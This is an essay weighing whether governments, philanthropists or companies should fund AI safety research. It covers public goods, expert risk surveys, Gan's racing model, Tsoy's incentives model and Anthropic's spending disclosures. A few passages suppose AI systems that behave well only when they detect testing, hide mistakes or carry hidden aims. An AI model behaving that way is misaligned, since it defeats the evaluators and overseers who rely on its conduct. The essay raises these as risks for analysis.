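# Who should pay for research on a safe transition to advanced AI: governments, philanthropists or the market

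## The argument and the terms it uses

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Safety research is meant to lower the chance that these systems cause serious harm. It includes alignment (making an AI system pursue what the people responsible for it intend), interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), testing, and work on rules and institutions. Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, already pay for some of it alongside their capability research, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more. People disagree about whether anyone else should pay, and how much.

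AI developers could pay for research on a safe transition to advanced AI, or donors could fund it through grants and governments through taxes. Relying on developers means trusting that their own interests will lead them to do enough of it. Many economists and philosophers argue that companies will do too little because the benefits are widely shared, distant and uncertain, as they are for asteroid defence. Some critics reply that companies have strong commercial reasons to sell AI that behaves well. Others doubt that public or philanthropic funding works any better than the market.

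The question has become practical. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The tasks they can complete have grown much longer since then. AI systems have also solved long-open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the leading developers.

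### The five premises

The case for outside money needs all of the following to be true:

1. Advanced AI carries a serious risk.
2. Research can lower that risk.
3. Companies will not pay for enough of that research.
4. The expected benefit of paying for more exceeds the cost, even early on and under uncertainty.
5. Governments or donors can do better than the market alone.

People disagree with the argument at different points. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary rejects premise 1. Someone who fears the danger but doubts that anyone can study systems that do not exist yet rejects premise 2 or wants to wait. A developer's chief executive could accept both premises but reject premise 3, believing that the company has enough reason to do the work itself.

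Premise 5 needs its own defence, because a market can fail and the government that steps in can fail as well. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, explains why societies spend too little on their own survival, and several of his reasons count against governments. Countries can wait for other countries to pay. A government that prevents a disaster has nothing to show voters, because nothing dramatic happened. The free-market Mises Institute criticised an early form of the argument more bluntly, objecting that its remedies were all statist and that the state was itself the greatest catastrophe. That goes too far as a general rule, but the fact that companies underspend does not by itself show that the state should pay.

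### The economic terms

A *public good* is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people can't be stopped from using if they don't pay. A street lamp, for example, gives the same light to households that didn't help pay for it, so each household has some reason to hope that its neighbours will pay. The same is true of countries and the risk of human extinction, since every country benefits when the risk falls, whether or not it paid to reduce it.

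An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in a decision. A man who runs a leaf blower at seven on a Sunday morning clears his lawn but disturbs his neighbors. Similarly, a developer that releases a dangerous model collects the revenue but bears only part of the harm.

Two more terms divide up the value of a research result. The *appropriable return* is the part that the payer can keep as profit, and the *spillover* is the part that goes to others. If a baker spends months working out how to make a good gluten-free croissant, her appropriable return is what she earns before the bakery across the road copies it. The rival's profits and its customers' enjoyment are spillover. A company looking only at its profits will do the research if the appropriable return (*a*) is greater than the cost (*c*), but society gains whenever *a* plus the spillover (*s*) is greater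 than *c*. Such a company would turn down a $10 million project that would return $6 million to it and $50 million to everyone else, although the project is worth more than five times its cost.

Leigh writes the same gap as MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that a little more effort M to reduce the risk benefits society more than it benefits whoever makes the effort. In his model, the risk rises with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, D. Profit and strategic advantage push companies and states to build up A, while much of the value of D goes to rivals and to people not yet born. Leigh models this gap rather than measuring it, and safety work that also improves a product would be an exception.

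*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A driver who doesn't buy a $4 parking ticket and has a one-in-ten chance of a $60 fine faces an expected cost of $6, so the driver should buy the ticket. Premise 4 applies the same calculation to a very large loss whose probability nobody knows well.

To include lives in such a calculation, economists use the *value of a statistical life*, which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If cyclists will pay $70 for a helmet that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the implied value is $7 million. The Harvard Crimson reported the same figure in 2005 as a median from research on American workers. The figure is based on how people treat small risks to themselves. Nobody has observed what they would pay to stop everyone dying at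 once, so applying the figure to that case is an assumption.

### What a smooth transition covers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that alignment is only part of the job. It gets most of the attention, so a funder could easily overlook the rest. They argue against a common view among people who expect superintelligent AI, which is that either alignment fails and humanity loses control for good, or it succeeds and aligned AI solves everything else.

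MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could make technology advance faster than people and parliaments can respond. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the efficiency with which models use it grows about tenfold, so AI research effort grows about 25-fold. If those trends last until AI does as much research as people do, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. In their thought experiment, which squeezes the century after 1925 into ten years, leaders have 31 hours to deal with the Cuban missile crisis.

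Much could go wrong at that pace even if AI does what its owners want. New technologies could put bioweapons and drone swarms within reach of more people. Whoever controls the most capable systems might seize power, and alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent this, since a system that faithfully serves a would-be dictator counts as aligned. No institution has settled what rights digital beings should have, or who may claim resources in space. AI could also make public reasoning worse when it most needs to improve. Bengio and colleagues divide present risks into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Their division leads to a similar conclusion, because alignment bears mainly on malfunctions.

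Some of this work could wait until better AI can help with it, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think some is needed sooner, because certain dangers will arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence does, and because some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before then. They would start now on spreading data centres and chip supply across democratic countries, on AI tools for collective decision-making, and on the design of new institutions.

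This wider definition strengthens premise 3 of the funding argument, since a developer can sell a better-behaved model but has no customer for research on how to limit the developer's own power. It also makes premise 2 harder to defend, because testing whether a paper on property rights in space has lowered any risk is more difficult than testing whether a technique makes a model more honest.

### How the argument developed

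The argument is older than the current AI industry, and AI had only a small part in its first version. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge and economist Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to disasters that could end civilisation, valuing a life at $2 million. Insurance Journal later used this value to calculate an expected loss of $12 billion a year from an asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people and has a 1-in-250,000 chance of striking in any year. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) added the rule that makes such sums usable, which is to compare the yearly cost of protection with the yearly expected loss, not the total.

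Posner did write about machines more intelligent than people. MIRI, a research institute devoted to the subject, quotes him in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers* as expecting them within decades and warning that they might have little use for us. But according to the legal scholar Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, Posner kept them out of his main analysis because they needed decades of further science before they became a real threat. Parson was persuaded that the risks Posner did analyse deserved more effort. He was less impressed by the general method, which he thought Posner had developed thinly and applied unevenly, and he found that the persuasive parts rested on arguments specific to each risk. Economists who apply one formula to every catastrophe are still open to that criticism.

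Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, argued that reducing extinction risk matters more once the value of all future human lives is counted. He also called extinction risks market failures, because an individual who pays to reduce them notices no benefit. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) later brought that passage into the technical literature on AI. The philosopher Bostrom gave the argument from future lives its best-known form in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012, printed in the journal *Global Policy* in 2013). An existential risk is usually defined as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom argued that, on many theories of value, even a small reduction in that risk has enormous expected value.

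Around 2015 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, considered the risks of advanced AI as a possible funder. It asked what the problem was, what a donor could pay for, and who was already paying. It found very little money in the field. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants, and the two best-known institutes each ran on about $1 million a year. Open Philanthropy said it did not know when human-level AI would arrive, or whether such AI would act as an agent with goals. It concluded that extreme uncertainty, combined with plausible danger and very large stakes, favoured preparing. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and now head of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, suggested that the military use of advanced AI might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

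Mainstream economists came to the question late. The Stanford economist Charles Jones admitted, DT Next reported, that the question of how much to spend had at first struck him as "too open-ended" for standard economics. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, nevertheless built a model in which spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even with no value placed on future generations. Matheny and Bostrom had relied heavily on the value of people who do not exist yet, so a reader who gives such people no weight could dismiss their conclusions. Jones's argument requires only that people alive now value their own lives about as highly as they seem to when they buy safer cars.

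In a published comment, *Existential AI risk* (2025), Chevalier called the core of Jones's conclusion incontrovertible but pointed out that he never says who should do the spending. She applied appropriability to countries. A government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first, but a government that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), also concluded that society invests far too little in safety. Joshua Gans, who titled his account of the debate *i think we will be ok*, was not alarmed.

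### What AI researchers think the risk is

Premise 1 needs a probability, and the largest body of expert opinion comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In one question, they asked how likely the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also saw at most one of three further questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which differed in the cause or period they named.

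| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

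The means exceed the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. On each of the three extinction questions, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

These figures are rough. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it should be no more likely than all of them combined, yet the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those asked about AI advances in general. Either the wording or chance in who got which question caused this. Only 15% of the people invited took part, although Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Expertise in building AI also does not make someone an expert forecaster. When other researchers asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, for the chance that AI causes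 extinction by 2100, the median was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts in the same study. That question left out disempowerment, which explains some of the gap with the larger survey but probably not all of it.

Familiarity with the subject also seems to matter. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. The survey answers are also old. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 the *FAQ* of her organisation, AI Impacts, still described those results as forthcoming.

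Premise 1 holds whichever estimate a funder accepts, though the amount worth spending differs greatly between them. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is slightly above the mortality risk of around 0.3% that Jones gives for COVID-19, which governments did not treat as negligible.

In the larger survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. Grace and colleagues also described one central alignment problem to respondents, that an advanced system gives you exactly what you ask for rather than what you want. Most called this problem important and hard, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

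## Sorting safety research by whether companies will pay for it

Premise 3, that companies will not pay for enough safety research, is true of only some projects. A donor who funds work that a developer would have done anyway buys no extra safety, so funders need a way to test each project. A good test is how much of the benefit a company could keep if it paid for the project itself.

### The capture test

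Suppose a project costs $100 million and is worth $2 billion to society. A company's break-even share is the cost divided by the benefit, or 5%. A company that captures 3% of the benefit would earn $60 million, so it would decline, and outside money could bring about a project worth 20 times its cost. If the company captures 6%, it would earn $120 million and fund the project anyway, so outside money would add nothing.

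The share of the benefit that a company must capture to break even falls as projects get better. If the same $100 million bought $20 billion of benefit, the company would need to capture only 0.5%. So even a company that captures very little of the benefit will fund the cheapest and most effective safety work, but it will stop too early. The inequality in Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture, MSB(M) > MPB(M), is consistent with this because it compares the benefits of the next bit of effort, not the total benefits. A developer with a large safety team can still be spending too little, and a funder should look at the projects that just missed that developer's cutoff.

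A profitable project can also lose out to a more profitable one. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) points out that safety research, capability research and customers all use the same chips. If capability research would bring in $150 million using the chips meant for the $120 million project, the developer has a reason to use them for that instead.

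Nobody appears to have measured capture shares for safety research, so a funder has to estimate them from whatever pulls them down. Leigh's framework helps with this. He separates two ways in which effort can reduce risk:

dp/dM = (∂p/∂A × ∂A/∂M) + (∂p/∂D × ∂D/∂M)

Here p is the probability of extinction, M is effort, A is dangerous capability and D is defensive capacity. The first term covers effort that slows the growth of A, and the second covers effort that builds D. For AI, Leigh includes more powerful models, greater autonomy, cyber capacity and AI-assisted research in A, and alignment, interpretability, testing, monitoring and institutions willing to delay a release in D. He expects innovation to produce too much A relative to D because the rewards for building A are easier to keep.

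### What customers will pay for

People with more faith in the market point to customer demand. In an interview published by Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses, which do not want a model that makes things up or produces harmful output. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said. Kahn reported in Fortune, in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted more broadly in *Want to win the AGI race?* that commercial and social pressure would drive companies to solve alignment.

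The argument gets stronger as AI improves. A business can put up with a chatbot that misreads one question in fifty, but it will not leave an agent alone with its accounts for a day if the agent ignores instructions or hides its mistakes. On this view, alignment is a large part of what makes an advanced system worth buying, so companies competing for customers will pay for it without anyone's help. The essay *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* calls such work an alignment windfall, meaning safety work that also makes the company money. An alignment tax is safety work that costs the company money. Companies under pressure will look for windfalls and try to get rid of alignment taxes.

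But customers pay to avoid the faults they would notice. One reply to Aschenbrenner was that companies that solve only the problems that block sales may end up with systems that merely appear safe. A model that behaved well because it detected when someone was testing it would satisfy its buyers. Another reader defended Aschenbrenner by noting that he also counted on governments, the media and industry standards. That makes his prediction more plausible, but a prediction that relies on those pressures doesn't support leaving the work to the market.

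Amodei herself told the Stanford audience that safety and revenue no longer matched as well as they had. Models now improve so fast that the two conflict over timing. Anthropic had held back its Mythos-class model over the risk of cyber warfare, although its customers would have loved to use it. This shows that a developer can choose caution even when it loses revenue. But customers may still want the model, because most of the people at risk from a cyberattack are not the ones buying it.

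Competitors also get part of the benefit. When a developer publishes a method for making models more honest, or loses the researcher who invented it, its competitors' products improve too. Capability findings leak in the same way, so leakage alone cannot explain why companies would underfund safety research more. But a developer can charge for a capability lead while it lasts, whereas a method for preventing a catastrophe does the most good when every developer uses it, and by then it gives none of them an advantage.

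Some people in the field think the answer is to sell safety as a separate product. *AI safety needs startups* argues that markets are terrible at pricing safety, but that for-profit companies may still be the best way to spread it because the alternatives lack their resources, feedback and distribution. *There should be more alignment driven startups* goes further and proposes that investors fund neglected alignment research and receive outsized rewards if it works. Another essay, *Why is no one trying to align profit incentives*, compares outside testers of AI models to the cybersecurity firms that technology companies already hire.

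This argument works well for delivering safety tools, since a start-up may well get a monitoring tool into a thousand businesses faster than a university would. It works less well for research whose results nobody can own. An investor gets an outsized reward only if the start-up can keep others from using what it finds, and anyone who reads a proof that a training method is unsafe can use it. The essay on profit incentives also concedes that alignment sold as a service would not address some of the core problems.

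### Reputation, lawsuits and losses too large to pay

Harm to outsiders can still cost a developer money if it leads to bad publicity or a lawsuit. Dario Amodei took the reputational argument further in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* in 2024, saying that the way his company competes could start a "race to the top" on safety. If buyers and recruits reward the safer company, its competitors have to copy it.

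Lawsuits add to the pressure on companies. According to an analysis in Lawfare, existing tort law (the law on compensating people for harm) gives a developer a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it. A developer that negligently builds, stores or releases a system may have to pay for the resulting injuries and property damage. Companies can therefore bear some of the cost of harm to third parties.

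Companies bear less of the harm they cause when it is hard to trace. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Their example is a system that lets users make intimate images of people without their consent. The harm falls on the victim, who is not the customer. A court would have to divide blame among the developer, the company that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user, and it might not be able to link the harm to any particular design choice. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about whether these work in the long run.

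Very large losses raise a different problem, because liability is effectively capped at what a company can pay and the victims absorb the rest, according to another Lawfare article. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026), gave the example of someone using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage. The company, then worth about $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had paid for all of it. Ball concluded that companies have little incentive to avoid such harms when doing so is costly. Baker accepted the structure of the argument but thought "little incentive" was too vague.

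An example with invented probabilities shows why Baker has a point. By Ball's figures, the company's owners would bear at most 16% of the damage. Suppose $100 million of research would cut the chance of the attack by 0.1 percentage points. The research would be worth $5 billion to society and $800 million to the owners, so they should pay for it. If it cut the chance by only 0.01 points, it would be worth $500 million to society but $80 million to the owners, and they would decline. The cap on losses therefore leaves a sensible company with a reason to buy very effective protection, but not less effective protection that would still be worth the cost to society.

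### Owners, staff and people not yet born

A catastrophe that kills everyone would kill the people who work at AI companies too, which is perhaps the most intuitive reason to expect developers to be careful. The value of a statistical life gives a rough idea of how large this incentive is. The American government generally uses $10 million, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. At that value, a developer with 5,000 staff (an invented number) should be willing to pay $500 million to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, just to protect its staff.

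That would pay for plenty of research, but the same amount per person for about 340 million Americans comes to $34 trillion. The staff receive about 0.0015% of the American benefit and an even smaller share of the world's. Self-preservation therefore gives a developer good reason to fund the most effective safety work, but almost no reason to fund a project that costs $2 billion for each percentage point of risk removed, even though such a project would be a bargain for the country.

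Managers also probably favour short-term revenue growth over long-term safety, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Many of the leading developers are start-ups that spend far more than they earn, so a manager may doubt that the company will still exist by the time the research brings any benefit.

Delay matters even to a company that is sure to survive. If the $120 million from the project with a 6% capture share arrives after ten years, a company that wants a 10% annual return values it at $46 million today and turns the project down. Leigh notes that economists often discount the future at 3% to 5% a year. At those rates, the full $2 billion is worth between $1.2 billion and $1.5 billion today, so society should still want the project.

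People not yet born have no influence on the company because they cannot buy its products, sue it or vote for a government that would restrain it. This is why Leigh calls extinction the ultimate market failure. A funder who gives future people no weight can drop this cause from the list and keep the rest.

### Racing

Jones told Gilson that the competition between developers is a "classic prisoner's dilemma", where each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them. The developers all race because each expects its rivals to press on whatever it does, so it would lose the lead by slowing down and remove little of the danger. Each may also believe that it is more careful than the others, which makes racing seem almost responsible.

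Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to one that doesn't, and governments face a similar choice if they think other countries are taking fewer precautions. One anonymous expert among the 272 who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected firms to release models even when they understood internally that very large harms were probable. This is one person's opinion, but it matches what the theory predicts.

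In November 2026, Gan modeled the race from the point when AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all of them. Moving slowly lowers the risk because it leaves more time for safety research.

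Gan asks how much risk an extra month must remove before a lab will accept the delay. If one rule bound all the labs, the answer would be *r*, the monthly discount rate, because delay would cost them only time. For a lab racing against others, the answer is

N*r* + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ is how much an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The discount rate appears N times because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. With three labs, that share is one third, so the total danger removed has to be three times as large before the lab will wait. The second term is the value of taking the prize from somebody else, which is worth a lot to one lab and nothing to the industry. Gan sets *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A common rule would then accept a month's delay that lowered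 the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would want about 8.3 points, or 33 times as much.

| Situation in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
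| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that the racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The fit fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, and most of the researchers in Grace's survey would put it lower. Gan also holds safety research at 5% of computing power, so a funder can use the model to explain why companies might go too fast, but not to show that they spend too little on safety.

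In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research improves, because a safer technology makes racing less dangerous. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. If real developers behave like this, a funder should expect to lose about a quarter to a third of what its research would otherwise achieve.

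One careful company cannot fix the problem either. When a single lab in the model adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Gan finds that full sharing of capability research would end the race, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the whole danger of its own work. Spillovers can therefore be helpful too. In practice, however, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

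### Tsoy's model of ordinary accidents

Most economic models of AI risk explain why companies would do too little. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found a setting in which some of them do more than is good for their own industry. One provider sells access to a language model, and several competing businesses use it to serve their customers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies move in this order:

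1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and customer demand sets the prices.

Each party anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last one. Only the agencies lose reputation or pay fines when accidents happen. The provider has an indirect reason to care about safety, because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model.

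An agency's cost for each unit it sells is a fixed amount plus

b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the agency's own safety data, n is the provider's, b is the size of the penalty for accidents, and β is how fast accidents fall as the data grows. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. Each agency keeps adding data until the last item costs as much as it saves.

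**Why the agencies invest so much.** An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from other agencies. Those sales are a gain to the agency but cancel out across the industry. Dividing one of Tsoy's formulas by another shows that, with m agencies, an agency gains (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much from cutting its own costs as the industry does, where γ runs from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. For five agencies and a γ of 0.5, that is about 2.3 times. If β is 1, the agencies end up with about 50% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit.

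"Too much" here means more than would be best for the industry's profits. In the same example, the agencies still invest less than would be best for companies and customers together, and it takes at least eight agencies to reverse that. Tsoy's main measure of the customers' interest also leaves out any direct harm to them from the accidents. Competition also shrinks profits, so adding rivals can lower the total amount of safety training.

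**The provider may invest too little.** Safety training by the provider helps every agency, so it is often efficient for the provider to do the work. But the capture test applies here too, because the provider is paid only through fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the agencies. Suppose that the provider keeps half of the benefit under a subscription fee, that ρ is 0.5, and that the agencies still do some training of their own. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider collects a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would be willing to pay for more if they acted together, but each one negotiates alone. Underinvestment is not certain, because fierce competition makes agencies value a safer model more, which raises fees.

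The model also implies that a modest gift of safety data to the provider would save the agencies money but prevent no accidents. When the provider adds safety training, each agency cuts its own by the same effective amount, so total safety stays the same until the provider contributes more than the agencies wanted in the first place.

Making the provider liable wouldn't necessarily help. If a regulator only moved part of the agencies' liability to the provider, the provider would recover the cost through higher fees and investment would stay the same.

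Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk from the model. It covers toxic output, unqualified advice and similar errors, which happen often enough for a company to learn from them and do little enough damage for it to survive. The model also assumes that AI does not disrupt the industries that use it, which is more plausible for a travel agency's chatbot than for advanced AI. Tsoy did not test the model on data from real companies. The model supports the claim that businesses will pay to prevent embarrassing accidents, but not the claim that they will pay to prevent one that would kill everyone.

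### Six kinds of research

The table below sorts safety research by how much of it companies are likely to fund. The ratings are judgements based on the capture test, and individual projects will differ.

| Kind of research | What the company can keep | What goes to others | Likely private supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reliability | Sales to customers who want dependable models | Improvements that rivals copy | High |
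| Security | Protection of its own models and its customers' data | Protection of outsiders from stolen or misused models | High for its own losses, low beyond them |
| Interpretability | Easier debugging and a better reputation | Early warning of dangers that customers can't see | Medium |
| Independent testing | Buyers' trust | Public knowledge about risks, including bad news | Medium where buyers demand it, otherwise low |
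| Exploratory theory | Very little | Nearly everything | Low |
| Governance | Some influence over future rules | Better rules and limits on developers' power | Very low |

The market's defenders are most clearly right about research that makes products more reliable. For instance, training models on people's ratings of their answers made the models safer and easier to sell. A donor who funds more of this work is likely to replace money that companies would have spent.

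Security is harder to classify because the same project can protect both the company and the public. A developer has a strong reason to stop a competitor from stealing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But it will decide whether to pay for more protection based on its own potential losses, and a hostile state or criminal group could use the model to do far more damage than the developer would suffer.

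Interpretability is the most contested of the six. Knowing why a model fails helps engineers fix it, so developers have a commercial reason to fund some of this work. But the benefit that matters most to a funder is being able to tell whether a well-behaved model has hidden aims, and a buyer who is happy with the model won't pay to find out. Bengio and colleagues add that tools for interpreting and verifying models still rest on assumptions and rarely perform as well as other methods, which further weakens the commercial case.

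Independent testing has paying customers, as the comparison with cybersecurity firms suggests, but a developer that pays for a test and can choose another tester next time has some power to discourage bad findings. Outsiders who want to do the work without the developer's money face other obstacles. The leading companies have more capable systems in-house than they offer to the public, and they limit what they disclose about training data. Independent researchers also can't afford to repeat the largest training runs, which Bengio and colleagues expect to cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. A funder of this independent work may therefore need to secure access as well as provide money.

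Companies have almost no commercial reason to fund exploratory theory. It might take ten years or lead nowhere, and if it succeeds, anyone can use it. It is also fairly cheap, so a developer whose founders worry about extinction may pay for some out of conviction, but other funders can't count on that continuing once the developer is short of money.

Governance research has the fewest private buyers, although companies do pay for some useful policy work. It is therefore the safest choice for a funder who can support only one kind of research and wants to avoid paying for work that a developer would have funded. But a lack of company funding doesn't show that a project is useful, since companies may have passed it over because it is not worth doing.

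## Measuring what is spent on safety research now

A funder who has found a kind of research that companies neglect still needs to know who else pays for it, since $10 million matters more to a field with a budget of $20 million than to one with $2 billion. To estimate current spending, the funder has to define safety research, choose a period, count each dollar once, at its original source, and allow a range for amounts that payers keep secret. This is difficult because payers disclose different kinds of figures. One developer reports a share of its computing power, one donor reports a grant budget, and the best-known statement about the American government includes a cut but not its size.

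### Developers

One of the most detailed disclosures is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers how the company divides its computing power. In a sample week, 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The share was about 12% for research driven by AI itself. Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

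In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Monitoring a model already at work is different from doing research, and the percentages leave out the large amount of compute Anthropic uses to serve customers. Safety monitoring took 12% of the compute for AI-driven research and 6% of all the compute counted, so 6 to 12% is not a range of uncertainty. If the AI-driven research is part of that total and makes up a quarter of it, the share for the rest is 4%.

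Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

Turning the share into dollars requires the company's accounts. Anthropic's draft S-1, the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public, gave no figure for safety spending, according to *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* in The Indian Express. The company told investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and has unclear returns.

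The public version of the S-1, from 26 October, puts compute and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks*. Six percent of that is $537 million. If the July week was typical, this is a rough upper limit on spending on safety compute as Anthropic defines it, because the calculation assumes that all the compute went to research. If only half did, the figure would be about $270 million.

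Staff could cost nearly as much. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. If 500 of them worked on safety at a full cost of $1 million a year each (both numbers are invented), they would add $250 million per half-year. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic acknowledged compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on human expertise.

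Calculating an industry total would require the same numbers from Anthropic's rivals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI each use for research and for running their models. Those estimates could supply the totals, but not the share that goes to safety. Applying Anthropic's 6% to all five would be a guess, and perhaps a high one, since Anthropic presents itself as putting safety first.

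Developers also pay outsiders. Thinking Machines offers grants of up to $50,000 each for work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The grants are credits for the company's own service, which may cost it much less than their face value if the machines would otherwise stand idle. Anthropic has made a $200 million commitment to work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Some of that could count as work on rules and institutions, but a study of job losses probably should not.

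### Donors

Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, offered around $10 million for work on how countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan can help make the arrival of advanced AI safer. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million. When Open Philanthropy surveyed the field around 2015, $10 million from Elon Musk stood out, and this call offered about the same amount for one specialised topic.

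A single funding call is weak evidence of the total for all donors. To find that total, someone would have to go through each large donor's grants for the same year and separate the amounts promised from the amounts paid.

Much more money could come from developers' shares. Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of theirs, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A public benefit subsidiary wholly owned by Anthropic holds about 847 million shares, worth about $63 billion at an assumed listing price of $74. None of this is safety spending yet, and it could go to other causes. If some reaches safety research, a funder will have to decide whether to record a developer or a donor as the payer.

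### Governments

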